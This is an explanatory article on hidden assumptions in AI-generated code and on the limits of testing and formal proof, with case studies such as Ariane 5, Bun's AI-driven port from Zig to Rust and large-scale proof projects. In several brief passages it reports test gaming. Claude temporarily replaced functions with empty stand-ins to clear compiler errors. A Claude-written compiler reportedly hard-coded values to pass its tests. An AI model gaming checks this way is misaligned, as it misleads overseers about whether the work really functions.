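# Hidden assumptions in AI-generated code and failures outside its tested conditions

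## What tests show about a program and what generated code leaves unstated

Implicit assumptions in AI-generated code are choices that a program depends on but nobody asked for. When a person describes a task to a large language model in ordinary language, the description is almost never complete. It may leave open how long the input can get, whether the data can have gaps, what the neighbouring software guarantees, or what should happen when something goes wrong, and the program has to do something definite in each case. If the tests rest on the same choices as the program, they pass, and the program fails later, with real users and real data, in a case that neither the program nor the tests allowed for.

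Software engineers have argued since around 1970 about how much a passed test shows about a program, and most of the ideas needed to debate AI-generated code today come from that argument.

### Basic terms

A program's *specification* is a statement of what it must do and under which conditions. For a program that averages exam marks, the specification could be "given a list of one or more marks, return their sum divided by their number." The words "one or more" express a *precondition*, a condition that must hold before the code runs for the result to be right. Given an empty list, this program would have to divide by zero.

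A *test suite* is a collection of automated checks, each of which runs the program on a chosen input. The *test oracle* is whatever determines whether the output is right. It is usually an expected answer that somebody wrote down beforehand, such as 70 for the marks 60 and 80. If the expected answer is wrong, a wrong program can pass.

The *environment* is everything the code relies on but does not contain, including the operating system, settings, libraries (ready-made code by other people) and their versions, and the school database that supplies the marks. Course slides from the University of Colorado (2003) give the example of a program that is correct on a machine with 64 megabytes of memory but fails on one with 32. The code's *tested conditions* are the inputs, environment, data size and load under which people ran it before release. *Deployment* means running the code for real users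 and real data.

### Four choices in seven lines

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, defines an *implicit assumption* as one that the request does not state, that the code behaves as if it held, and that has at least one alternative that would also have satisfied the request while giving meaningfully different code. Wu counts two versions as meaningfully different if they visibly behave differently on at least one input that the request does not exclude. The choice of a variable name, which requests usually leave open, does not count because renaming a variable changes nothing that a user could observe.

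Wu, whose system lists such choices alongside the code, finds four unstated ones in a seven-line program by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The task was to find two numbers in a list of integers that add up to a given target. The program goes through the list once, keeps a table of the numbers already seen, and checks the table for the number that would complete a pair with each new one. It returns the positions of the two numbers rather than the numbers themselves. It stops at the first pair it finds, as if there could be only one. If no pair exists, it returns an empty list rather than reporting an error. It also uses extra memory for the table to save time, rather than trying every pair in turn.

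Now run the request on the list 1, 4, 6, 9 with the target 10. Two pairs fit, 1 with 9 and 4 with 6. Programmers count positions from 0, so several reasonable programs give these results:

| Reading of the request | Result |
|---|---|
| Positions, going through the list once with a table | [1, 2] |
| The numbers themselves, same method | [4, 6] |
| Positions, trying every pair from the left | [0, 3] |
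| Positions of every pair | [0, 3] and [1, 2] |

All of them do what the request asks. The method affects speed and memory, and when a list has two matching pairs, it also determines which pair the program returns.

These choices differ in how easily a test exposes them. A tester who expected the numbers would notice on the first run that the program returns positions. Exposing the empty list takes an example with no pair, which a careful tester would probably write. A list with two pairs is easier to forget, particularly for someone who also took "two numbers" to mean that only one pair exists. Trying every pair is noticeably slow only on long lists. It takes 45 additions for ten numbers but about 500 billion for a million, or some 83 minutes at a hundred million additions a second. The version with the table needs about a million steps for the same list, and memory for up to a million entries.

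### Inputs, environment and scale

Such assumptions can be sorted by what has to change before they break. Assumptions about *inputs* break when different data arrives, such as an empty list or a second pair. Assumptions about the *environment* break when a library has a new version or another program expects a different format, even if the data stays the same. Assumptions about *scale* break when the data grows or more people use the program at once, even if each item looks like those in the tests.

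Wu uses six finer categories. Input validation and most of what Wu calls error policy belong with inputs, and performance belongs with scale. Data format, persistence and security mostly concern the environment, since they depend on what other software expects, where the program keeps its data and who can reach it. Some assumptions fit more than one category. One of Wu's examples is a login system that keeps its record of who is logged in inside the program's own memory. Restarting the program logs everybody out, which is an environment problem, and adding a second server to carry more users creates a scale problem because a login on one server does not exist on the other.

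How often each category appears depends heavily on the tasks. Wu found input-validation choices in 86% of 180 tasks and performance choices in 76%, but persistence choices in only 4% and security choices in 3%. However, 150 of the tasks came from two standard collections of short exercises, which contained no persistence or security choices. The average program was under eleven lines long. The low figures are therefore very weak evidence of how common these choices are in software that stores data and connects to other services.

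### Why passing tests is limited evidence

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic case against relying on tests. In *On the reliability of programs*, he considered a single instruction on his university's computer, multiplication. The machine worked with numbers of 27 binary digits, so it could perform 2^54 different multiplications. At 2^14 a second, trying each once would take 2^40 seconds, roughly 30,000 years. Any feasible test covers a tiny fraction of the cases, and Dijkstra argued that it can miss whole classes of critical ones. This is the reasoning behind the often-repeated line that testing can show that a program has bugs (errors), but never that it has none.

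Dijkstra also worried about program size. If a program has N parts, each with probability p of being correct, and the parts fail independently, the probability that the whole program is correct is about p^N. For a thousand parts that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

Dijkstra's famous remark about testing is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, gives two exceptions that Dijkstra himself discussed. If a program has few possible inputs, one can test them all. A test can also show that a program is correct for the specific inputs it covers, but even this requires a correct oracle and an unchanged environment.

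*Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), by John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, contains a theorem that properly structured tests can prove a program correct. Testers choose inputs by a criterion, such as running every line at least once. As the University of Maryland's *Software Testing* (2010) summarizes it, a criterion is *reliable* if all test sets that satisfy it behave the same, and *valid* if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies it can reveal that error. If a program has an error and the criterion is valid, some test set that satisfies it fails. If the criterion is also reliable, all the other sets that satisfy it fail too. So if even one of these sets passes, the program has no errors. However, no computable criterion is both reliable and valid.

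If the person who asked for the two-number program wanted the pair that starts earliest in the list, then [0, 3] is the right answer above and the code with the table is wrong. Two tests, a list with one pair and a list with none, run all of its lines, and both pass. With the list 1, 4, 6, 9 added, the suite still runs every line but fails. Running every line is therefore an unreliable criterion, and anyone who depends on it depends partly on luck. Goodenough and Gerhart made the same point with their own examples. Researchers who study generated code still start from Goodenough and Gerhart's question. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) does, and it describes running every statement as a relatively weak standard.

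A tester who believes that no list ever holds more than one pair might test only such lists. This selection rule is reliable, since every test set it permits will pass, but it is invalid because none of those sets can reveal the error. A test suite that shares an assumption with the code has the same problem, and adding more tests under that assumption does not help.

A further gap lies between the program and the world. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguishes three things that people easily confuse. A requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification, S, is what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, where its sensors and switches are. Facts about the world, E, connect the two and hold whatever the machine does. The system works if R follows from E and S together, which logicians write as E, S ⊢ R.

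Jackson's example is a lift that should stop level with the floor. As the car rises, a sensor turns on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The software then switches the motor off, and the car coasts upward for another 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. If wear in the machinery lets the car coast for 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high. The software still meets its specification, and any test that feeds it a simulated sensor signal still passes.

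In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes a handbrake that releases itself when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to move off. But air conditioning also speeds up the engine. Van Lamsweerde also suggests that a serious incident with an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in the rain may have come from the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving along the runway, which can be false when there is a film of water on the surface.

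Jackson points out that the boundary between the machine and the environment depends on who is building what. For the developers of an operating system, the programs that run on it are part of the environment. Likewise, the rest of the program is part of the environment for an AI system that writes one function. A request that describes only the function leaves out most of E.

### What a clean test run is worth in numbers

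A passed test is still evidence that a program works, and one can calculate how strong that evidence is when tests are drawn at random from real use. If a program fails on a share p of real uses, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if all n tests pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 300 tests without a failure put the rate below about 1%.

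Tests are "drawn from real use" only if each kind of case appears in testing with the same probability as in operation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Engineers call this distribution of cases the operational profile. The tests must also be independent of one another, and the oracle must always be right. A suite of hand-picked examples is not a random sample, so the 3/n bound does not apply to it, however many examples it has.

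What if the sample misses part of real use? Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treat the general problem of tests whose mix of demands differs from the mix in operation. The extreme case is easy to do by hand. Let q be the share of real use that is unlike anything in the tests. The tests give no information about that share, so in the worst case the program fails on all of it. On the remaining 1 − q the old bound holds. Altogether the failure rate is below

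q + (1 − q)(3/n).

With q at 2% and 300 clean tests, that is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. Further tests of the same kind help less and less:

| Clean tests (n) | Bound if the tests cover all real use | Bound if they miss 2% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

The right-hand column never falls below 2%. This is not an estimate of how often the program fails, since the code may well handle the missing 2% perfectly, but the tests give no grounds for believing that it does. Testers also can't learn q from the tests, so one who thinks that every list has at most one pair will set q to zero and use the middle column.

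Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, split the uncertainty in a similar way, into a statistical part that sampling reduces and a structural part for regions of input that no method has resolved yet. In one example, a safety monitor can go wrong only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of its traffic. Random tests land there about once in 176 tries. Their tool proves in a single step that the other 99.43% is safe, then samples only inside the small region, where each test is worth 176 ordinary ones. A test aimed at the missing region can therefore lower the floor under the bound. But their method starts from a known distribution of inputs and a stated property to check, and when an assumption is implicit, often nobody has written these down.

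### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off its path about 37 seconds into the launch sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 got its attitude and velocity from an inertial reference system whose design, especially its software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the system's sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. Ariane 4 had needed this so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, a feature they had used once, in 1989. During those 40 seconds, the routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

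On Ariane 4 the value could not get that high so early in the flight. The developers had looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left three unprotected, including this one, to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%. They reasoned that each of the three either had a physical limit or a large margin of safety. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit, running identical software, had failed in the same way a moment before. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

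The equipment tests covered environmental conditions beyond those the engineers expected for Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test used it. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real unit, partly because the unit was already considered fully qualified. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. In Jackson's terms, the specification stayed the same while the facts about the world changed. Every Ariane 5 launch fell outside the conditions in which that routine had been tested, so q in the bound was 1 and Ariane 4's clean record gave no assurance about Ariane 5.

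Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the assumption, but the source code contained no justification for it, and the volume of documents hid it from outside reviewers. Generated code may contain assumptions that nobody discussed. Among other remedies, the board told the project to "identify all implicit assumptions made by the code and its justification documents". It also asked for complete simulations with real equipment, range checks on every internal variable, explicit limits on the use of each item, and backups that would survive a software fault.

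Today's proposals for AI-generated code divide along similar lines. Some people think better tests are enough, because a more varied suite would expose nearly all of these failures before release. Others think only formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, can cover conditions that nobody has run. A third group wants unstated requirements made explicit while the code is being written, so that a person can confirm or change them. A fourth expects wrong assumptions to pass every check, and would rely on controls at release to catch the failures and limit the damage.

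## The view that better tests are enough

People who think better tests are enough start from the fact that a test measures what a program does, whether a person or a model wrote it. Nearly all the software in use today was released with tests but no proof of correctness, and most of it works well enough. When it fails, good developers add a test for that failure, so an old test suite is also a record of assumptions that turned out to be wrong. An AI system can run such a suite thousands of times and repair the code after every failure. Dijkstra was right that tests rarely rule out every bug, but hardly anyone holds human programmers to that standard. In practice, it matters whether the remaining failures are rare and mild.

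### The Bun port

The main example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and whose command-line tool is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Until May 2026, most of Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Bun crashed and leaked memory because some code released memory too early, twice or not at all. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects most code that would release memory too early or twice.

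*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the developers' own account of the port. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude did the port, so the account comes from a company with an interest in the result. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand.

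The test suite made a faster route possible. It is written in TypeScript, a dialect of JavaScript, so it can run unchanged against a version of Bun written in any language. On Linux it makes 1,386,826 checks, or assertions, in 60,624 tests.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had Claude record the results in a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. One copy wrote each piece and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible, but handed some memory to a library for later use and then released it immediately.

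None of the translated code worked at first. Untangling the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, and for a while Claude removed such errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. Early on, 972 test files failed on the project's test servers, and two days later the number was down to 23. On 14 May, eleven days after the start, the whole suite passed on all six platforms with no test skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged just over a million new lines into Bun's main codebase. Sumner had read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig and checked that the reviewing copies were catching the differences between them.

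Even this suite was not completely independent of the old code. One test required Bun to report an error when reading a settings file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version needed less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

### Cost and behaviour in use

Before the merge, the port used about $165,000 worth of Claude at list prices. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Anthropic paid less, since it sells access at a margin. Lockwood (2026) objects in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the figure seems to leave out the test servers and does not cover the work after the merge. On 27 July, Bun's bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 on 9 July, and there was still no stable release. Lockwood estimates that at $10,000 a day the total would be approaching $800,000. The daily rate is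 a guess, but the objection about later work is fair.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since a release on 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy, which independently confirmed that the new code had shipped. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs, also launched a public beta on the port. With the old version, Prisma had memory leaks, and its pool of database connections did not recover when a machine was paused and resumed. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the port handled both problems.

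This is good evidence, but it covers less than the number of installations suggests. Claude Code is a single program, and a million copies of it mostly use the same parts of Bun in the same way. For the earlier bound, they are a very large sample from a small part of the operational profile.

Sumner did not treat the clean test run as sufficient for a release either, only for merging the code and committing to the rewrite. Before the stable version came out in August, the team went through eleven rounds of automated security review, tested Bun's parsers with generated inputs, and let volunteers use a preview.

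### What a million checks missed

By 8 July the developers knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one) and had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The 19 include an example of each kind of broken assumption: about inputs, the environment and scale.

The input was text in an encoding that uses two bytes at a time, but the text had an odd number of bytes. The old code ignored the leftover byte, and the new code crashed.

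The environment problem came from the way Bun is built, with a *debug build* for finding errors and a *release build* for users. In Zig, both builds evaluate the condition inside an "assert" check. The Rust check that Claude chose is removed from release builds, along with anything inside it, and in one place it contained a step that the program needed. This broke live updating of web pages during development in some projects, but only in the release build, so no test run on a debug build could have caught it.

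The scale problem came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the old code had room for 2,048 names per block, while the port had room for only 64. This lowered the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceed.

More problems appeared after the stable release. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list at least 15 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. For example, downloads with a time limit of four seconds or less could stop too early, and on macOS Bun could not find some addresses that exist only inside a company's private network. The notes do not identify which of these regressions came from the port, and some may have come from the many new features in 1.4.0. Version 1.4.1 then introduced two more regressions that Bun had to fix, which at least shows that ordinary changes to Bun can also introduce bugs that its test suite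 misses.

Kelley (2026) objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that if the test suite had been good enough to catch everything, the Zig version would not have had so many bugs, and asks why anyone should trust the same suite to check a million new lines. Kelley created Zig and is openly hostile to Sumner, but the argument does not depend on that. The Zig version leaked about 3 megabytes every time a program used it to bundle a typical small project, even though the suite had many tests for memory leaks.

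Kelley's objection is weaker for a port, which only has to behave like the original, so a bug that both versions share is not a regression. Line-by-line translation also preserves many correct decisions that no test covers. The test suite therefore had less to establish than it would for a new program, and the port also relied on the compiler, the reviewers and the old source code. The objection still holds where the translation was unfaithful and no test covered the difference, which is where the 19 regressions occurred.

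Defenders of testing would say the suite should have been more demanding. Three methods make a suite more demanding in different ways, and a small function can illustrate them.

### Generating inputs and checking a rule

Suppose a restaurant asks for a function that splits a bill evenly among the guests. The first version divides the total, in cents, by the number of guests, drops any fraction, and charges each guest the result. It passes two example tests, both with totals that happen to divide evenly: 900 cents among three people is 300 each, and 1,000 among four is 250 each.

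In *property-based testing*, the tester states a rule that must hold for every input instead of writing expected answers. Here the rule is that the shares add up to the bill. A tool then generates hundreds of inputs and checks the rule on each. If it picks group sizes from 1 to 20 with equal probability, about 82% of random bills leave a remainder, so the error shows almost at once. For example, when three people split 1,000 cents, the shares add up to 999. Most tools then look for the simplest case that still fails, such as two people splitting one cent and each paying nothing, which reveals the assumption that bills divide evenly.

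The repaired function hands out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first guest. A bill of 1,000 cents among three becomes 334, 333 and 333, and the rule holds.

The tester still has to tell the tool what inputs to generate, and that choice can also contain a hidden assumption. Bun crashed on an odd number of bytes only when the text started with a particular two-byte marker. Random bytes start with that marker once in 65,536 tries on average, and only half of those inputs have an odd number of bytes. A tester who knew about the marker would put it at the start of every input and find the bug in two or three attempts.

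### Comparing two implementations

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and reports every difference in their outputs. It needs no separate rule for correct output, because each program serves as the test oracle for the other.

Say the restaurant already has a bill splitter in Python, and the new function is a translation into Rust that uses the same formula. The tester replays last year's transactions through both. On ordinary bills they agree. But the records contain a refund, a bill of −1,000 cents for three people, and there they differ:

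| | −1,000 divided by 3 | Remainder | Shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | −334 | 2 | −333, −333, −334 | −1,000 |
| Rust | −333 | −1 | −333, −333, −333 | −999 |

Python rounds whole-number division down, and Rust rounds it towards zero. With a remainder of −1, the Rust code has no "first guest" to adjust, so the restaurant refunds a cent too little. The code assumed that bills are never negative. The sum rule would have caught this too if the tool had generated negative bills, but a tester who thinks of a bill as money that guests owe would probably start the range at zero. Real records can include refunds even if the tester doesn't think of them.

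Most of Bun's 19 regressions were errors of this type, in which identical code had different meanings. The comparison also would have missed any error that the Python version shared, because the two versions would have agreed.

### Planting faults

*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. A tool makes many copies of the program, adds one small fault to each, and runs the test suite on all of them. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies that fail at least one test. A faulty copy that passes every test shows something the suite does not check.

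Suppose a test suite contains the two examples and the sum rule, and six guests split a bill of 1,000 cents. The correct shares are 167 cents each for the first four guests and 166 cents each for the other two.

| Planted fault | Shares | Does the suite notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays the leftover cents | 166 for everyone | Yes, they add up to 996 |
| Everybody pays one cent more | 167 for everyone | Yes, they add up to 1,002 |
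| The first guest pays all of the leftover | 170, then 166 for the rest | No |
| The last guests pay it instead of the first | 166, 166, then 167 for the rest | No |

The score is two out of four. The third fault was missed because no test checked whether the split was even, which was the whole request. Adding the rule that no two shares may differ by more than a cent catches this fault and raises the score to three.

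The fourth copy still passes, and it isn't clearly wrong, because the restaurant never said who should pay the odd cents. Both versions satisfy the request but give visibly different results, which fits Wu's definition of an implicit assumption. So a surviving copy can point to a gap in the tests, a question for the customer, or neither. For example, calculating the remainder by subtracting the share times the number of guests from the total changes the code but never the result, so no test could catch it. Someone has to decide which case each surviving copy is, and a large program may have thousands.

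Mutation testing measures a test suite only against the kinds of faults the tool can insert. It works well for finding lines that no test really checks, but much less well for finding cases the program has no code to handle. For example, altering the bill splitter's arithmetic won't reveal that a guest might want to pay only for their own meal.

### These methods in Bun after the port

Some of this is now routine for AI-assisted projects. After the merge, Bun's developers set up continuous *fuzzing* of every parser, the parts that read code and data files. Fuzzing is related to property-based testing, but it usually checks only a very weak property, that the program does not crash. Bun's fuzzer is coverage-guided, meaning it keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and makes variations of it. When it finds a bug, it passes the input to Claude, which reproduces the problem and proposes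 a fix for a person to review. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

That small yield from so many runs suggests that parser crashes had become rare, at least for inputs the fuzzer could reach. The result does not put a bound of 3/n on the failure rate, because the fuzzer looks for unusual inputs instead of sampling from real use. A parser that returned a wrong answer without crashing could also pass all 100 billion runs.

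In October, the same team used differential testing on a port of a Microsoft tool that finds type errors in TypeScript programs, such as text where a number belongs. The port passes all 51,210 checks in TypeScript's official conformance suite, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that for a program this complex "conformance tests aren't enough". The developers deliberately broke the configuration of 72 popular open-source projects, for instance by removing required libraries, and compared the port's error messages with those of the original. Every error had to match in file, line, column and code. For Anthropic's own TypeScript library, the port and the original gave identical output in all 16 configurations, with 596 errors.

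Breaking the projects was sensible because a well-kept project produces few errors, so two checkers could agree on it by printing almost nothing. And the official suite, however large, contains only cases that somebody thought to include.

### Where the right answers come from

Bun had two things that made this possible. First, it had oracles to check the new code against. The old version defined the right behaviour for nearly everything, and Node.js, an older JavaScript runtime that Bun is meant to replace, is a standard too. Second, it had tests written by people who had not seen the new code and so could not have copied its assumptions. Bun added 1,517 of Node's own tests to its suite for version 1.4. It passes 403 of Node's 415 tests for web traffic but only 22 of 110 for the debugging interface. Such failures are useful because they show where Bun still differs from the standard. Gergely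 adds two practical conditions: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on the model without knowing how well it will work.

Most new software has neither an oracle nor independent tests. If a clinic asks for a booking system, there is no earlier version to compare it with, and no standards body has written tests for it. If the model that writes the system also writes the tests, both may be based on the same guess about what the clinic wants.

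Paul Dix, a software developer quoted in Willison (2026), thinks critics make too much of the fact that Bun had an oracle to compare against. He argues that developers can build a verification system first, and that AI, with proper direction, can then keep refining even very complex software until it works. But because Bun did have an oracle, its port is weak evidence for projects that start without one.

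For some programs, building the oracle first is clearly feasible. In the two-number task, a version that tries every pair is slow but simple, and it only has to run in tests. Comparing it with the faster version on random lists will soon produce a list with two matching pairs, on which the versions disagree. The developer then has to decide whether it matters which pair is returned. If any pair will do, checking that the two numbers add up to the target is a better oracle than either program. If the earliest pair is required, the slow version can serve as the oracle.

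The booking system is a harder case. Tests written beforehand can check that two patients never get the same slot, but that check is wrong for clinics that double-book on purpose because patients often fail to turn up. Someone has to ask the clinic what it wants, because neither a second implementation nor a million generated bookings can settle that.

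## The view that only proof covers untested conditions

Property-based testing, differential testing and fuzzing all run a program on particular inputs, so they don't show what it does on the rest. Advocates of formal verification want a proof that covers every input. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) makes their case at length. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, and so has a stake in whether that case is accepted.

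De Moura accepts that testing catches many bugs quickly and with few resources. Besides the problem of shared assumptions, though, an AI system can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. His example is a Claude-written C compiler that is said to hard-code values to satisfy its test suite.

The case studies in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* give further examples from *SWE-bench*, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix real reported problems and each project's tests grade the result. In these studies, a formal specification distinguishes the buggy code from the later fix, but the project's own tests do not. However, people already knew about these bugs, which makes it easier to write a specification that rules them out.

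### From precondition to checked proof

A specification for formal verification usually pairs a precondition with a *postcondition*, a condition that must hold when the code finishes. Logicians write this as {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. A verifier turns this into mathematical statements called proof obligations, and the code meets its specification if all of them are true.

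For the bill splitter, the precondition could be that there is at least one guest and the bill is not negative. The postcondition is that the shares add up to the bill and no two differ by more than a cent. Dividing a bill of T cents among n guests gives a quotient q and a remainder r, with T = qn + r and 0 ≤ r < n. The first r guests pay q + 1 cents and the other n − r pay q. Together they pay

r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = qn + r = T.

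Every share is either q or q + 1, so the second half of the postcondition holds too. This argument covers every bill and group size, including those no testing tool would have generated.

Without the requirement that the bill is not negative, the proof fails, because r is −1 in Rust for the earlier refund. The developer must either rewrite the code to handle refunds or put the precondition back. If the precondition is put back, any verified program that calls the bill splitter needs a proof that it never passes it a refund. De Moura argues that proving brings assumptions to light in this way, because a wrong assumption leaves an obligation that nobody can prove.

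In Lean and similar systems, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof. The user has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because if a model makes something up, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for nearly all software. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. By Kleppmann's calculation, that is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of code. For most systems, bugs cost less than such a proof would. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would reverse this and make verification mainstream.

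An experiment that de Moura describes supports the same conclusion. With little human guidance, Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude then proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also be true of a "compressor" that left the data unchanged, so the tests were still needed. Claude itself chose the one-gigabyte limit because it was enough to complete the proof.

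Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far bigger project with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated inputs to a library's functions. The project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, another proof checker.

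Some of the programs had bugs that Claude had to patch before it could complete the proof. It found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

The resulting guarantee is strong but narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it applies to 239 test programs, within a model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. Each part of the guarantee leaves something out:

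| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The program is one of the 239 fuzz tests | Functions, or ways of calling them, that these tests do not use |
| It is single-threaded | Errors that occur only when several parts of a program run at once |
| The input is under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| It runs on the modelled RISC-V and Linux system | Versions for other processors, and anything the model gets wrong |
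| It exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong answers |

Within those limits, the proofs cover every possible input under 64 MB. No fuzzer could try them all, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Anthropic compares the project with the 20 person-years that seL4 took. The comparison is fair for labour, but the seL4 proof established more. It showed that the kernel behaves as its specification describes, whereas a library that always returned the wrong answer could still be proved never to crash. Claude also proved one result of the stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format.

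The restriction to RISC-V may soon matter less. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days after Anthropic's announcement, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86, a far more widely used type of processor. Both projects verified compiled code, so their proofs don't assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

### The midpoint of a binary search

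Proofs also depend on assumptions, and an old example shows how one can go unnoticed. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. The program stores the first and last remaining positions as *low* and *high* and calculates the midpoint as (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounded down.

In the 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary search program correct and tested it. Bloch (2006) revealed in *Extra, Extra* that the program had a bug. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same bug, which went unreported for about nine years.

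The proof requires the midpoint to lie between low and high. With ordinary whole numbers it always does: if low ≤ high, then low + high is at least twice low and at most twice high. But the program used 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum slightly above that limit wraps around to a negative number, 2^32 less than the true sum. With low at 1,500,000,000 and high at 1,600,000,000, this happens:

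| | Unlimited integers | 32-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| low + high | 3,100,000,000 | −1,194,967,296 |
| Midpoint | 1,550,000,000 | −597,483,648 |

No list has a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error. The bug appears only in lists of more than about a billion elements. Bloch says such lists were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006, so the code assumed that lists would stay below that size. Calculating low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the problem, because high − low is only 100,000,000 here, and adding half of it to low gives 1,550,000,000.

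Bentley's reasoning was valid for unlimited integers, but the computer's integers had a maximum value. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic requires a proof that the sum stays within that limit, so it would reject the program until somebody changed the formula or added a precondition that the list has at most 2^30 elements. Bentley's proof would therefore fail today, but only because the verifier's developers thought to model the size of integers.

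Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes the same mismatch in the opposite direction. It asked three leading models of the time to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python, where integers have no upper limit. Given the largest C integer, the Python version returns the next number, while the C standard leaves the result undefined. None of the models noticed this difference. Trail of Bits wants tools that can prove such a translation preserves the code's meaning. But a proof would need either a precondition that excludes the largest integer or a decision about what should happen to it, and the C code does not show what its author expected.

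### Specifications that ask for too little

A verifier can also accept a program because the specification barely constrains it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proofs but points out that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues also ran an existing method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, on 164 short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition at all. For those, the verifier had checked things like whether the code finishes,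 but not whether its answers were right in general. The method's prompt did not ask for postconditions, so the result shows more about what "verified" meant in that method than about what the model could do.

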